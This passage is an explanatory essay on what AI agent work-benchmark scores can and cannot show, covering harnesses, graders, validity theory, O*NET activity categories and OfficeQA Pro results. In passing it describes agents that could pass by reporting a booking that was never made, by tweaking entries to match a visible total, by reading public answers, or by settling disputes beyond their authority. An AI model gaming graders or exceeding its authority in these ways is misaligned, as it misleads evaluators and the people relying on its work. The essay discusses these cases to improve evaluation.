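# Task, setting, scored product and claim: what a work benchmark's score can show about AI

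## What a benchmark score is, and what people conclude from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. Developers and independent testers run an AI system through the tasks, mark what it produces and publish a score, usually a percentage. Because the tasks and marking are the same for every system, readers can compare one system with another, or this year's with last year's. Benchmarks for earlier language models mostly consisted of questions with known answers. A growing number now consist of work from offices and engineering teams, such as drawing up a risk-assessment form for a grants office, finding a spending figure in old Treasury bulletins and correcting it for inflation, or writing a script that copies records into cloud storage.

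Few people who read such a score care about those particular tasks. An employer wants to know whether the system could take over part of a job, and a purchasing department wants to know whether it is worth the price. So people conclude from the score that the system can do financial analysis, for example, or software engineering. A work claim is a statement, based on a score, that a system can do some kind of work. Whether the score supports the claim depends on how the score was produced.

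Testers use different terms. In its guide *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tests for a model. The guide notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing process.

### How a run becomes a percentage

Most work benchmarks test agents rather than bare language models. A language model takes in text and produces text. In an agent, the model works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and runs the loop.

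*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word "harness" to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records each step and collects the scores. Anyone who tests an agent is testing a model and its agent harness together.

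Benchmark scores are often published with only the model's name, although the harness can also make a large difference to the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks.

Once the agent stops, a grader scores its submission. The grader may be a program that runs tests or compares an answer with a key, a human expert, or another language model (which testers call "LLM-as-a-judge"). Experts and models often use a rubric, which lists the scoring levels and what a submission must contain to reach each one. The score can also depend on what the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. A grader that reads only that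 message will pass the agent even if the database contains no reservation, which a grader that checked the database could detect.

The score is then simple to calculate, but it depends on choices that aren't visible in the final figure. Each attempt at a task is a trial. The grader runs its checks on the trial, and the benchmark's designers decide whether the agent must pass every check or only earn enough points to reach a threshold. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of tasks passed. But an agent's results can vary from one attempt to the next, so the designers must also decide how many attempts count.

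An agent that succeeds three times in four on a given task has an expected score of 75% with one attempt. If it gets three independent attempts and needs only one success, a measure known as pass@3, its expected score rises to about 98%. If all three attempts must succeed (pass^3), it falls to about 42%. Anthropic recommends choosing the measure by how the agent will be used: one success is enough when a user can pick the best of several drafts, while a customer-service agent has to work every time. Averaging across tasks also hides how much an agent's success rate varies between them, since 90% on one task and 50% on another average to 70%.

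### Forty invoices

An invented example shows how a correct percentage can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks includes one from accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. An agent receives a file of 40 supplier invoices and the matching purchase orders, all typed, complete and in the same format. The prompt instructs the agent to reconcile each invoice with its order and submit a ledger showing what the company owes on each invoice, with the total at the bottom. The grader compares that total with the answer key's total of $86,400.

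The agent enters a $1,150 invoice as $1,450 and a $2,400 invoice as $2,100. The two $300 errors cancel out, so the total is still $86,400 and the agent passes. Its vendor then announces that the agent "does accounts-payable work".

Let eᵢ be the error on invoice i. A correct ledger requires eᵢ = 0 for all 40 invoices, but the grader checks only that e₁ + e₂ + … + e₄₀ = 0. Errors that cancel therefore pass, as they do here, where one supplier is about to receive $300 too much and another $300 too little.

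*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to analyze such a result. The benchmark task consists of the prompt, the files, the actions open to the agent and the ledger it must submit. The task stands for a work activity, a recurring kind of work that is larger than a task and smaller than an occupation. Here the activity is record-keeping, which is only part of what an accounts-payable clerk does. The tested setting is all the conditions of the test, including the tidy file, the tools, the role the prompt assigns, and the points at which the work starts and stops. This agent began with all 40 invoices, so it never had to ask a supplier for a missing one.

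The required work product is what the work must produce for the next person, here 40 correct entries that the person releasing payments can trace back to the orders. The scored product is the part of the submission that is graded, here one number.

With the pieces laid out, the supported claim, meaning the strongest work claim that activity, setting and scored product together justify, turns out to be modest. Given 40 clean invoices and their orders, this agent in this harness produced a ledger with the right total. The vendor's announcement goes beyond that in two ways, and they call for different remedies. The prompt required a correct figure for each invoice and the grader never looked at one. That is an evaluation gap, a requirement that the task or the benchmark's own claim states and the grading leaves unchecked, and the benchmark's designers could close it by comparing all 40 lines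 with a key. Approving payments and settling disputes are another matter. Neither the task nor the benchmark mentioned them, so they lie past a scope boundary, where the supported claim simply stops. No improvement in the marking of this ledger would carry the claim across. (Had the benchmark's designers themselves advertised it as a test of accounts-payable work, the missing payments and disputes would count as an evaluation gap as well, because the designers would have stated the requirement.)

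Unintentional errors may well cancel to the dollar so rarely that an agent with the right total will nearly always have the right lines. Evaluators could test this assumption by checking the lines in a sample of passing ledgers. The assumption is weaker if the agent can see the expected total somewhere in its files and adjust an entry to match. Checking only the total is appealing because a program can do it instantly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate marking can draw evaluators toward whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they set out to measure.

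Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Hua and colleagues read the test code for 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and found 13 in which a submission could alter content from the source data and still pass every test. This count doesn't measure how often agents actually submit such work.

Narrow marking can also give an agent too low a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

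### Where the framework comes from

Yining Hua, Hongbin Na, Cyrus Ayubcha and Levi Lian published the framework in May 2026 and revised it later that year. They complained that designers of benchmarks for knowledge work describe the tasks, the software environment and the metric, but leave the work itself implicit. The May version has three steps (name the activity, specify the setting, score the product) and ends in a supported claim. The revision replaces the steps with four fields for a benchmark's designers to fill in, and changes some of the verdicts on particular benchmarks.

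The main difference is that the revised version has separate fields for everything the work requires and for the part that earns marks. "Score the product" could refer to either, and the two are very different in the invoice test.

| Term | May 2026 version | Revised version | In the invoice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work activity | Step 1: name the activity | Represented activity | Record-keeping |
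| Tested setting | Step 2: specify the setting | Tested setting | Clean file of 40 invoices with matching orders |
| Required work product | Within step 3 | Required work product | 40 correct, traceable entries and a total |
| Scored product | Step 3: score the product | Evaluated result | The total |
| Supported claim | Closing statement | No field of its own; follows from the four | Produced the right total from clean invoices |

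Hua and colleagues took the ideas behind the first three rows from older research on how people organize expert work. The interest in activities goes back to the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control over kinds of work. This competition moves tasks from one profession to another, so an occupation's name is an unreliable guide to what its members do.

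The treatment of setting draws on two studies of people working with equipment. Lucy Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), watched office workers struggle with a photocopier's help system and concluded that people work out what to do from their immediate circumstances, using plans as one resource among several. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) and found that the calculation was spread across crew members, charts and instruments. On this view, an agent with different tools or a different role faces a different test, even if the prompt stays the same.

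The idea of a required work product comes from studies of cooperation between groups. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how amateur collectors and professional biologists at a Berkeley zoology museum worked together through "boundary objects", such as specimens and field notes, which each group could use for its own purposes. Paul Carlile later examined the same problem in product development, where a drawing or specification has to convey knowledge from one department to another and sometimes needs translating. The ledger in the invoice test is also a boundary object, passing from whoever reconciles the invoices to whoever pays them, and perhaps years later to an auditor.

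All of this research is about people, and it gives good reason to think that activity, setting and product matter. It does not show that four is the right number of fields, or that designers who fill them in build better benchmarks. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and suggest an experiment comparing design choices made with and without the fields.

### Validity

The remaining field, the part of the product that the grading examines, comes from validity theory, which studies what scores mean in educational and psychological testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation and, in his words, "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". Messick meant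 the principle to cover work samples and realistic simulations as well as written examinations, so it extends naturally to benchmarks.

Validity therefore applies to interpretations of the invoice test's result, not to the test itself. Concluding from a pass that "the agent produced the right total" is valid, but concluding that "the agent does accounts-payable work" is not, even though both conclusions rest on the same run and the same grader. Messick named two general ways for an interpretation to fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the ability in question (the "construct"), as happens when the grader ignores the individual entries. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that ability affects the score. Examples are a stray copy of the expected total in the agent's files and, if the claim is about the model alone, a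 change of harness.

More data will not fix either fault. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, considers a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly and is credited with "strong reasoning ability". The sampling error on that 86% is about three percentage points either way. With 50,000 similar questions it would shrink to about a third of a point, giving a very precise estimate of how the model does on such questions but no more support for the claim about reasoning ability. The chapter also imagines a coding benchmark with perfectly stable rankings whose designers copied the problems from a tutorial website. The top models are the ones that had the website in their training data, so their scores, though reproducible, measure memory.

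Messick's definition has a rival. For the psychologist Denny Borsboom, as *Validity* explains, a test is valid for measuring an ability if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. That makes validity a fact about the test and the world, whatever anyone concludes from the results. The textbook adopts Borsboom's account as its definition and Messick's as its method, on the grounds that scores alone cannot reveal what caused them and evaluators have to build a case from several kinds of evidence. (Michael Kane, another theorist behind the framework, treats that case as a chain of inferences from score to claim.)

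The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the invoice test. If more capable bookkeeping agents get the total right more often, then skill causes differences in scores, and the test might meet Borsboom's condition well enough to rank agents. But a company deciding whether to let one of them pay its suppliers needs to know whether the entries are right, and a pass on the total doesn't support the interpretation that they are.

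## Which work a benchmark task stands for

A vendor that tests its agent on 40 invoices and then says it "does accounts-payable work" is treating those invoices as a stand-in for an occupation. Another vendor could say the same test stands for spreadsheet work, or for arithmetic. Benchmark designers make this choice whenever they name what they are testing, and Hua and colleagues find that the usual labels are too broad, too narrow or too mixed to support a claim about work.

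Labels such as "healthcare", "legal" and "software engineering" tell a reader roughly which field or occupation a benchmark belongs to. But a field includes many activities, with different materials and standards, and the benchmark may test only a few of them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, a 2026 benchmark study, reports each occupation's score next to the number of relevant work activities it is based on. "Economist" gets 0.88, based on two of ten relevant activities, and "Market Research Analyst" gets 0.93, based on one of eleven. A reader who saw only the names and scores could conclude that the market research analyst's job is safer to hand to an AI, even though its score covers a smaller share of the relevant activities.

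"Retrieval", "summarization" and "question answering" each name only a component of a larger activity. A fraud analyst retrieves documents, but then has to pick out the ones that matter, work out what happened and in what order, and show the evidence for the finding. Hua and colleagues accept a retrieval score as evidence about investigation only if the benchmark also tests how the system selects, compares and interprets the documents and uses them in its final product. Other components are often used to represent whole activities too, such as a classification test used to represent inspection.

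Labels for agent benchmarks, such as "office task" or "browser task", mostly name where the agent works. In a single office task, an agent may search for a file, do a calculation, edit a document and send it to someone. This is closer to real work than a retrieval test is, but the whole task gets a single pass or fail, so the score doesn't show which activity the agent failed at.

### Several activities in one task

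Many benchmark tasks combine several skills. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed tasks from 43 agent benchmarks and found that 27.0% required a single skill, such as getting information, and 32.6% required four or more.

Whose activity the label describes also matters. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues classified conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from 2024, labeling the user's goal and the AI's actions separately. A typical conversation matched about three work activities for the user and six for the AI, and in 40% of conversations the two lists did not overlap. For example, when someone repairs a machine with a chatbot's help, the person is troubleshooting and the chatbot is teaching.

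Hua and colleagues therefore ask designers to separate the activities a task requires from those that only appear in the background. A practical test is whether the required work product could still be right if the agent skipped the activity or did it badly. Their three example tasks show how this works:

- OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about old Treasury bulletins, has a task on defense spending that requires record-keeping (finding the right figures in official records) and analysis (adjusting and comparing them).
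- An APEX-SWE task, in which the agent writes a script to copy user records into cloud storage, requires procedure-execution and record-keeping. Troubleshooting comes in only if the script fails. An agent whose script runs the first time never does any, so its pass is no evidence that it can.
- A task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional deliverables from 44 occupations, asks for a risk-assessment form for a grants office. This is design. Grants officers will later use the form to inspect applications and keep records, but the task ends when the agent hands the form over.

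The test has to refer to the required product, because the scored product can be much smaller. A model that remembered the Treasury answer could get full marks without opening a bulletin, so a test based on the scored product would make record-keeping look incidental even though the prompt calls for it.

Coders can disagree even when they have definitions to work from. When a second member of the team labeled the three tasks independently, two of the three activity labels matched only in part. After the team clarified its definitions, a third coder still partly disagreed on the GDPval task.

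### Eighteen activities from O\*NET

Hua and colleagues turned to O\*NET to give designers a common set of labels. This database, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes about 1,000 occupations through some 19,000 short task statements, which it groups into roughly 2,000 detailed, 332 intermediate and 41 generalized work activities. Hua and colleagues judged the detailed and intermediate levels too fine for consistent labeling, and the generalized level too differently organized for their purpose. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 332 intermediate activities as the best compromise, but their results partly support the concern about consistency. Human labelers reached a kappa of only about 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers attributed this to unclear boundaries between activities.

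The researchers started with 18,796 task statements and kept the 12,611 for occupations that need medium to extensive preparation. With help from the language model GPT-5.5, they then removed 147 that were mainly about physical labor, performance or routine clerical work, leaving 12,464. A stricter filter removed another 4,126. The researchers put back 34 about scheduling availability and clustered the resulting 8,372 statements.

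The researchers first had each statement rewritten as a phrase without professional vocabulary, so that a nurse's task and an engineer's could be grouped together if the work was similar. An embedding model then turned each phrase into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. After compressing each list to 15 numbers, they ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, which produced 108 clusters. It left more than half of the phrases, 4,487, outside any cluster as "noise". The researchers provisionally assigned these to clusters for later review.

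Reducing the 108 clusters to 18 activities took much human judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed broader labels in four rounds. The researchers rejected the first three sets, which had 38, 39 and 16 activities. The fourth had 19, which the researchers reduced to 18 by merging a cluster of clinical and nursing support tasks into procedure-execution. They then applied the 18 labels to all 12,464 statements.

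| Work activity | Statements | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Drawing a supported finding from evidence |
| Administration | 1,517 | Planning and maintaining an organization's resources or processes |
| Design | 992 | Specifying a system, plan or service that meets a goal |
| Inspection | 963 | Checking the state of something against a rule or standard |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Diagnosing a problem and fixing it or recommending a fix |
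| Record-keeping | 882 | Creating, updating, storing or retrieving official records |
| Teaching | 814 | Helping a learner gain knowledge or skill |
| Procedure-execution | 735 | Carrying out a set procedure to a standard |
| Representation | 615 | Speaking or acting for a client or organization |
| Coordination | 603 | Aligning people, timing and dependencies in shared work |
| Creative production | 543 | Making original media or text to a brief |
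| Fabrication | 505 | Planning or supervising the making or upkeep of a physical asset |
| Appraisal | 453 | Grading or valuing a case or object against a standard |
| Advising | 403 | Fitting a recommendation to a particular person or case |
| Investigation | 377 | Reconstructing an event or pattern from evidence |
| Emergency response | 212 | Stabilizing or triaging an urgent incident |
| Self-study | 186 | Keeping one's own skills up to date |
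| Rule enforcement | 30 | Applying rules of conduct or procedure |

The counts are numbers of O\*NET statements. They don't measure how many people do the work or how long they spend on it.

### How well the categories hold up

Different clustering methods can produce different groups from the same data, so Hua and colleagues also ran k-means, a second method, set to find 40 groups. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, corrected for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. These two scored 0.460, a partial match.

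Some of the shortfall comes from the setup, since 40 groups cannot reproduce 108. But the comparison also covered only the 3,885 phrases that HDBSCAN could place in a cluster, leaving out the rest as noise. It tested the clusters before people combined them into 18 activities.

To test the activities, two independent reviewers each saw 18 cards with example tasks and no labels. One recognized 15 of the activities and the other 16. Once they had the definitions, both matched all 18. Procedure-execution was the hardest to recognize. Its boundary with record-keeping is weak, since a clerk who follows a set procedure to update a customer's file is doing both.

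The perfect matching score shows that two people could tell the definitions apart using hand-picked examples. It doesn't show that coders would agree on an unfamiliar benchmark task, which is what a designer needs. The partial disagreements over the three example tasks suggest that agreeing on new tasks is harder. The checks also don't establish that 18 categories are better than 16 or 39, or that the categories match how people in companies divide their work. The clustering also contributed little to some categories. It included only 17 self-study statements, and the researchers added the other 169 when they applied the finished labels.

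The APEX-SWE task spans the weak boundary between procedure-execution and record-keeping. Hua and colleagues point out that its tests check procedure-execution (the script ran and put a file in the right place) but not record-keeping (the rows match the source). A designer who labeled the whole task "procedure-execution" might not think to check the rows. Still, the prompt names the file to upload, so the missing check is an evaluation gap whatever the label. The inventory is more useful as a reminder of what to look for than for settling what a task requires.

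### Which work the benchmarks cover

Common categories also let researchers compare benchmarks with the labor market. Wang and colleagues did this for 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, using O\*NET's categories. They built one tree that runs from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks, and another that ends in the 41 generalized work activities, which they call skills. From the larger benchmarks they drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, for a total sample of 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then labeled each sampled task with every branch that applied in either tree. For comparison, they analyzed US employment and median pay across 1,016 occupations.

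Human annotators agreed with the model's choices about 90% of the time. (The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, the appendix three annotators and 20 tasks per benchmark, but the agreement rates are similar.)

The sampled tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get very little attention, even where most of the work is digital:

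| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks neglect management, which is among the most valuable fields by total earnings, as well as low-paid personal care, so pay doesn't explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues think convenience is the better explanation, because designers favor tasks they can easily state in words and check automatically. The benchmarks concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people.

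Wang and colleagues capped most large benchmarks at 300 tasks, so in these percentages SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, counts about as much as OfficeBench, with 300. They also included only benchmarks in which an agent acts over several steps, so the 0.3% for law leaves out question-and-answer tests of legal knowledge. They acknowledge in the appendix that simpler question-and-answer tests cover many neglected fields well.

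Coverage figures are looser still, because a single task is enough to count a branch as covered. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 skills, or 85.4%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and finds only 24 covered. The two studies looked at different benchmarks, but coverage also depends heavily on how generous the mapping is. Under "Assisting and Caring for Others", the second study lists a translation benchmark and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Neither seems to reveal much about looking after people. Wang and colleagues themselves note that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without representing its real scope and complexity.

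A good test of programming can support a claim about programming, even if benchmarks as a whole don't match the mix of work people are employed to do. The mismatch becomes a problem when people treat the whole collection as evidence about work in general.

### From tasks to an occupation

Even a benchmark built around one occupation leaves some of that occupation's work untested. Let *c* be the share of the work that the benchmark samples and *s* the agent's success rate on that share. The agent's success rate on the whole occupation is then between *cs*, if it fails at everything else, and *cs* + (1 − *c*), if it succeeds at everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that the economist's score of 0.88 is a success rate and that the ten activities make up equal shares of the work. The benchmark samples two of them, so *c* is 0.2 and the range is about 18% to 98%. Neither extreme is likely,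 but narrowing the range requires evidence about the other eight activities.

Testing all ten would still not be enough, because tasks in a job depend on each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI does several of these steps in a row and a person checks only the last, every step has to succeed. If failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate success rates, so five steps with a 90% success rate each would all succeed only 59% of the time. A benchmark that tests each step separately, starting from correct inputs, would report 90%.

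The order of the steps matters too. In an example from the same paper, a workflow has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. Counting time in minutes:

| | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy step | 8 | 6 | 70% | 6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 8.6 |
| Hard step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 3.5 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 11.7 |

Neither kind of step is worth giving to the AI on its own, so if easy and hard steps alternate, the worker does all four by hand in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both and the worker only has to check once. That takes 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which cuts the total to about 24 minutes. Changing the order of the steps therefore raises the AI's share from none of them to half, even though its success rates stay the same.

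Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Using records of what people do with Claude, Demirer and colleagues found that a task was about four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI when a neighboring task did, after accounting for differences between kinds of work. Runs of AI-performed tasks were short, averaging 1.45 tasks. The researchers also tested the prediction that people use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. It held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. It did not show up clearly across O\*NET occupations, but the researchers used a language model to order those tasks because O\*NET doesn't record their order. They present all of these results as associations, not causal effects.

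Some of a job's difficulty lies outside any single task. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, give the example of a human-resources employee who has to determine some workers' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of it may conflict or be confidential. The researchers found that 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23%) claimed to test any organizational condition of this kind.

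Economists who add up tasks face the same problem. In a widely cited 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Eloundou and colleagues had warned their analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do their jobs, but that others have often left out this warning when reusing the numbers. Lee (2026), in *Position*, expects the errors to be systematic, overstating displacement in some jobs and understating reorganization in others, and recommends benchmarks that test realistic sequences of work within an occupation.

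### When a coarse label is enough

Much of this detail is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether AI systems are improving. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects under a very broad label. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This large improvement is clear without sorting the projects into 18 activities.

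Simplifying a task can even help. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that isolating technical ability sometimes requires holding organizational conditions constant. Hua and colleagues agree that a component test is enough to support a claim about that component, and that a simple measure can rank systems or forecast their performance if it has a record of predicting performance in the relevant work.

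Coarse scores for occupations also have some support, at least as rough rankings. Tomlinson and colleagues' scores, based on actual chatbot use, correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 estimates by Eloundou and colleagues, which were based on judgments about what AI could do. But both methods divide jobs into O\*NET activities or tasks and add them up again, so their agreement can't show that the adding up is sound. Such agreement isn't typical, either. Lund and colleagues cite a comparison of a decade of exposure scores in which many correlated weakly and some pointed in opposite directions.

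The coarse label is enough for judging whether an agent is better than last year's, but not whether it can do a particular kind of work. Suppose half the tasks in an office benchmark are record-keeping and half are coordination, and an agent's score rises from 40% to 60%. It may have improved at both, or it may have gone from 40% to 80% at record-keeping and stayed at 40% at coordination. The agent has improved either way, but a company that wants it to coordinate projects needs to know which happened.

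## The setting in which the work is tested

An agent that scores 80% on record-keeping tasks did so with particular files, tools and instructions. Another office may keep the same kind of records on a shared drive full of duplicates, with half the rules unwritten and known only to a supervisor. Hua and colleagues therefore want a description of the tested setting to include the condition of the materials at the start and any lasting changes the agent makes, as well as the tools, the role and the stage of the workflow.

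Many of a designer's choices about the setting do some of the agent's work in advance. If the designer has already found the right document, the score can't show that the agent would have found it. Other choices make the test harder than the job by taking away something an employee would have, so the score may understate what the agent can do.

### Materials

Someone collected the 40 invoices, checked that none was missing and put them all in one format before the bookkeeping agent saw them. A pass therefore doesn't show that the agent can read a photographed receipt or notice that a supplier has billed twice.

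Designers can attach a source or only name it, which makes finding it part of the task. In the GDPval task about grant applicants, the prompt names the federal rules on grants (2 C.F.R. Part 200) but includes no copy. The OfficeQA Pro question on defense spending names an inflation index that the agent must look up. If the designers had attached the relevant pages, they would have decided which evidence matters, and a good result would no longer support the claim that the agent can choose its evidence. Hua and colleagues regard writing a grant review from a prepared dossier and writing one after searching a whole archive as different kinds of work.

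The condition of the files also matters. The Treasury Bulletins in OfficeQA Pro (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) are scans of paper documents up to 1996 and digital files after that, with nested tables, changing units and long footnotes. Many of the PDFs came with a hidden layer of searchable text, which the researchers removed to test how well systems interpret the documents themselves. An analyst in a real office would presumably have kept that text, so the test is harder than the analyst's work in this respect.

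Agents may also have to decide which of several sources to use. The Treasury often revised its figures, so the same statistic can appear with different values in several bulletins. Agents frequently used the first plausible number they found, even when instructed to use the most recently published one. If a designer supplies only the final bulletin, agents no longer face this problem, but their scores can't show whether they can tell a current figure from a superseded one. Accounts payable work involves the same problem when a buyer amends a purchase order after the supplier has sent the invoice.

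### Tools and harness

An agent's results also depend on the tools it is given. In pilot runs of OfficeQA Pro, agents spent most of their time installing software for reading PDFs, and a single question could take two to four hours. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues then installed the software in advance. This was sensible, since few employers care whether an agent can set up its own computer, but the published times and costs apply only to agents that start with the software installed.

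Web access lets an agent look up missing figures, but it may also let the agent look up the answers, because the OfficeQA questions and answers are public. None of the models in the web-search runs cited them, but a later model might, and its score would then be poor evidence that it can work from the bulletins.

The standing instructions in a harness can also noticeably affect the score. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, wrote a general prompt telling OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, for example by converting each page to an image and looking at it. With the prompt, the agent inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and experts preferred its work to a human professional's five percentage points more often. The higher score is evidence about GPT-5 with that prompt, so it doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 checks its work without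 a reminder.

### Role

The same activity can be done by someone who makes a decision or by an assistant who drafts it for them. If the prompt makes the agent a drafter, someone else makes the final judgment, so a good draft doesn't show that the agent could be trusted to decide. If the prompt makes the agent the decision-maker and gives it nobody to consult, the test can't show whether it knows when to refer a case to someone more senior.

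Suppose the company with the 40 invoices lets clerks settle differences up to $50 and requires them to send anything larger to a manager. If the prompt tells the agent to "resolve all discrepancies," the agent would earn credit for settling a $900 dispute on its own, which would be a serious mistake for a clerk. To support a claim that the agent stays within its authority, the designer would have to state the limit, provide a manager the agent can message, and count a referral as the correct outcome for the larger disputes.

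### Starting point, end point and what carries over

An agent starts with files and systems in a particular state. In the APEX-SWE task on user records, it has the file, the login credentials and a running imitation of Amazon's cloud storage, so it never has to ask anyone for access. Because the task stops before deployment, a pass doesn't support a claim that the script would run safely on the company's real systems.

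The setting also determines whether an agent's changes carry over from one task to the next. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran each question in its own virtual environment, so that software installed for one question couldn't affect the next. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also means the agent never has to deal with its earlier mistakes, as a bookkeeper does when last month's errors are still in this month's ledger. A score from tasks that each start with a fresh copy can't show how the agent would do over a year.

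How much of the workflow a score covers depends on when the agent takes over. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the agent a reported issue and a snapshot of the code, so someone has already noticed and described the problem. The task also leaves out code review and deployment. The score therefore supports a claim about resolving reported issues, which is only part of maintaining software.

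### The same questions with different materials

OfficeQA Pro shows how much these choices can change a score. Databricks, a data-software company, built it from nearly a century of Treasury Bulletins, about 89,000 pages containing more than 26 million numbers. Nearly all of its 133 questions have numerical answers, and a question can require anywhere from one page to more than twenty. About 22% require a figure from the internet in addition to the bulletins, and 62% call for more than basic arithmetic, such as fitting a regression line. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed what the systems could use to answer them.

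Given only the question, every model scored under 3%. (The paper's abstract gives a looser bound of 5%.) With web search, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 11.3%. In both cases, the researchers made a single call to a model and limited its output to 50,000 tokens (word fragments). On about 80% of the web-search questions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached this limit before giving an answer, so its web-search score depends heavily on the limit.

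The researchers then gave agents the bulletins, either as the original PDFs or in "parsed" form, meaning the text and table structure that Databricks' own software had extracted from the pages. In some runs the agents had to search the whole archive, while in others they received only the pages needed for the answer.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Average |
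|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, PDFs | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
| Whole archive, parsed | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| Right pages, PDFs | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Right pages, parsed | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% | 59.6% |

Parsing the archive raised the average score by about 12.5 points, and giving agents the right pages raised it by about 17.5. With both kinds of help, agents still got four in ten questions wrong, mostly because they rounded too early or used the wrong formula. A designer who reported only the bottom row could claim that agents calculate fairly well from prepared pages, but not that they can find and read those pages in an archive.

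The setting can also change which system scores highest. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 64 of the 133 questions from the PDF archive and GPT-5.4 answered 48. With the parsed archive, Claude answered 72 and GPT-5.4 answered 75. Based on these results, a company with badly scanned files would have good reason to prefer Claude, while one with clean text would see almost no difference in accuracy.

The harness had a similar effect. When the researchers supplied the right PDF pages in a single call with web search, Claude scored 36.1%, GPT-5.4 57.1% and Gemini 52.6%. In the agent runs, each model had the same pages but ran in its own developer's harness. Claude rose by 25 points, from last place to first, while Gemini fell by more than 13. One possible reason for Gemini's fall is that all the agents used separate tools to extract the text from the PDFs instead of reading them with the model's own vision.

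Two features of the study affect how far its results generalize. First, Databricks makes both the benchmark and the parsing software that does well on it, so it has an interest in showing that parsing matters (though the gain appeared for all three agents). Second, the questions were chosen to be hard, so they are not a random sample of what people want to know from Treasury records. The researchers removed questions that the models of the time could answer from memory, then moved the ones that both of their best agents got right to an easier set. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would fail on about half of an analyst's ordinary questions.

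A figure can mislead when it is reported without its setting, as happens in the paper's abstract. The abstract gives the average score on the archive as 34.1% and then says that parsing produced an average relative gain of 16.1%. Applying that gain to 34.1% gives about 39.6%, but the agents averaged 46.6% with the parsed archive. The 16.1% matches the gain in the runs where agents already had the right pages.

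### Shorter instructions

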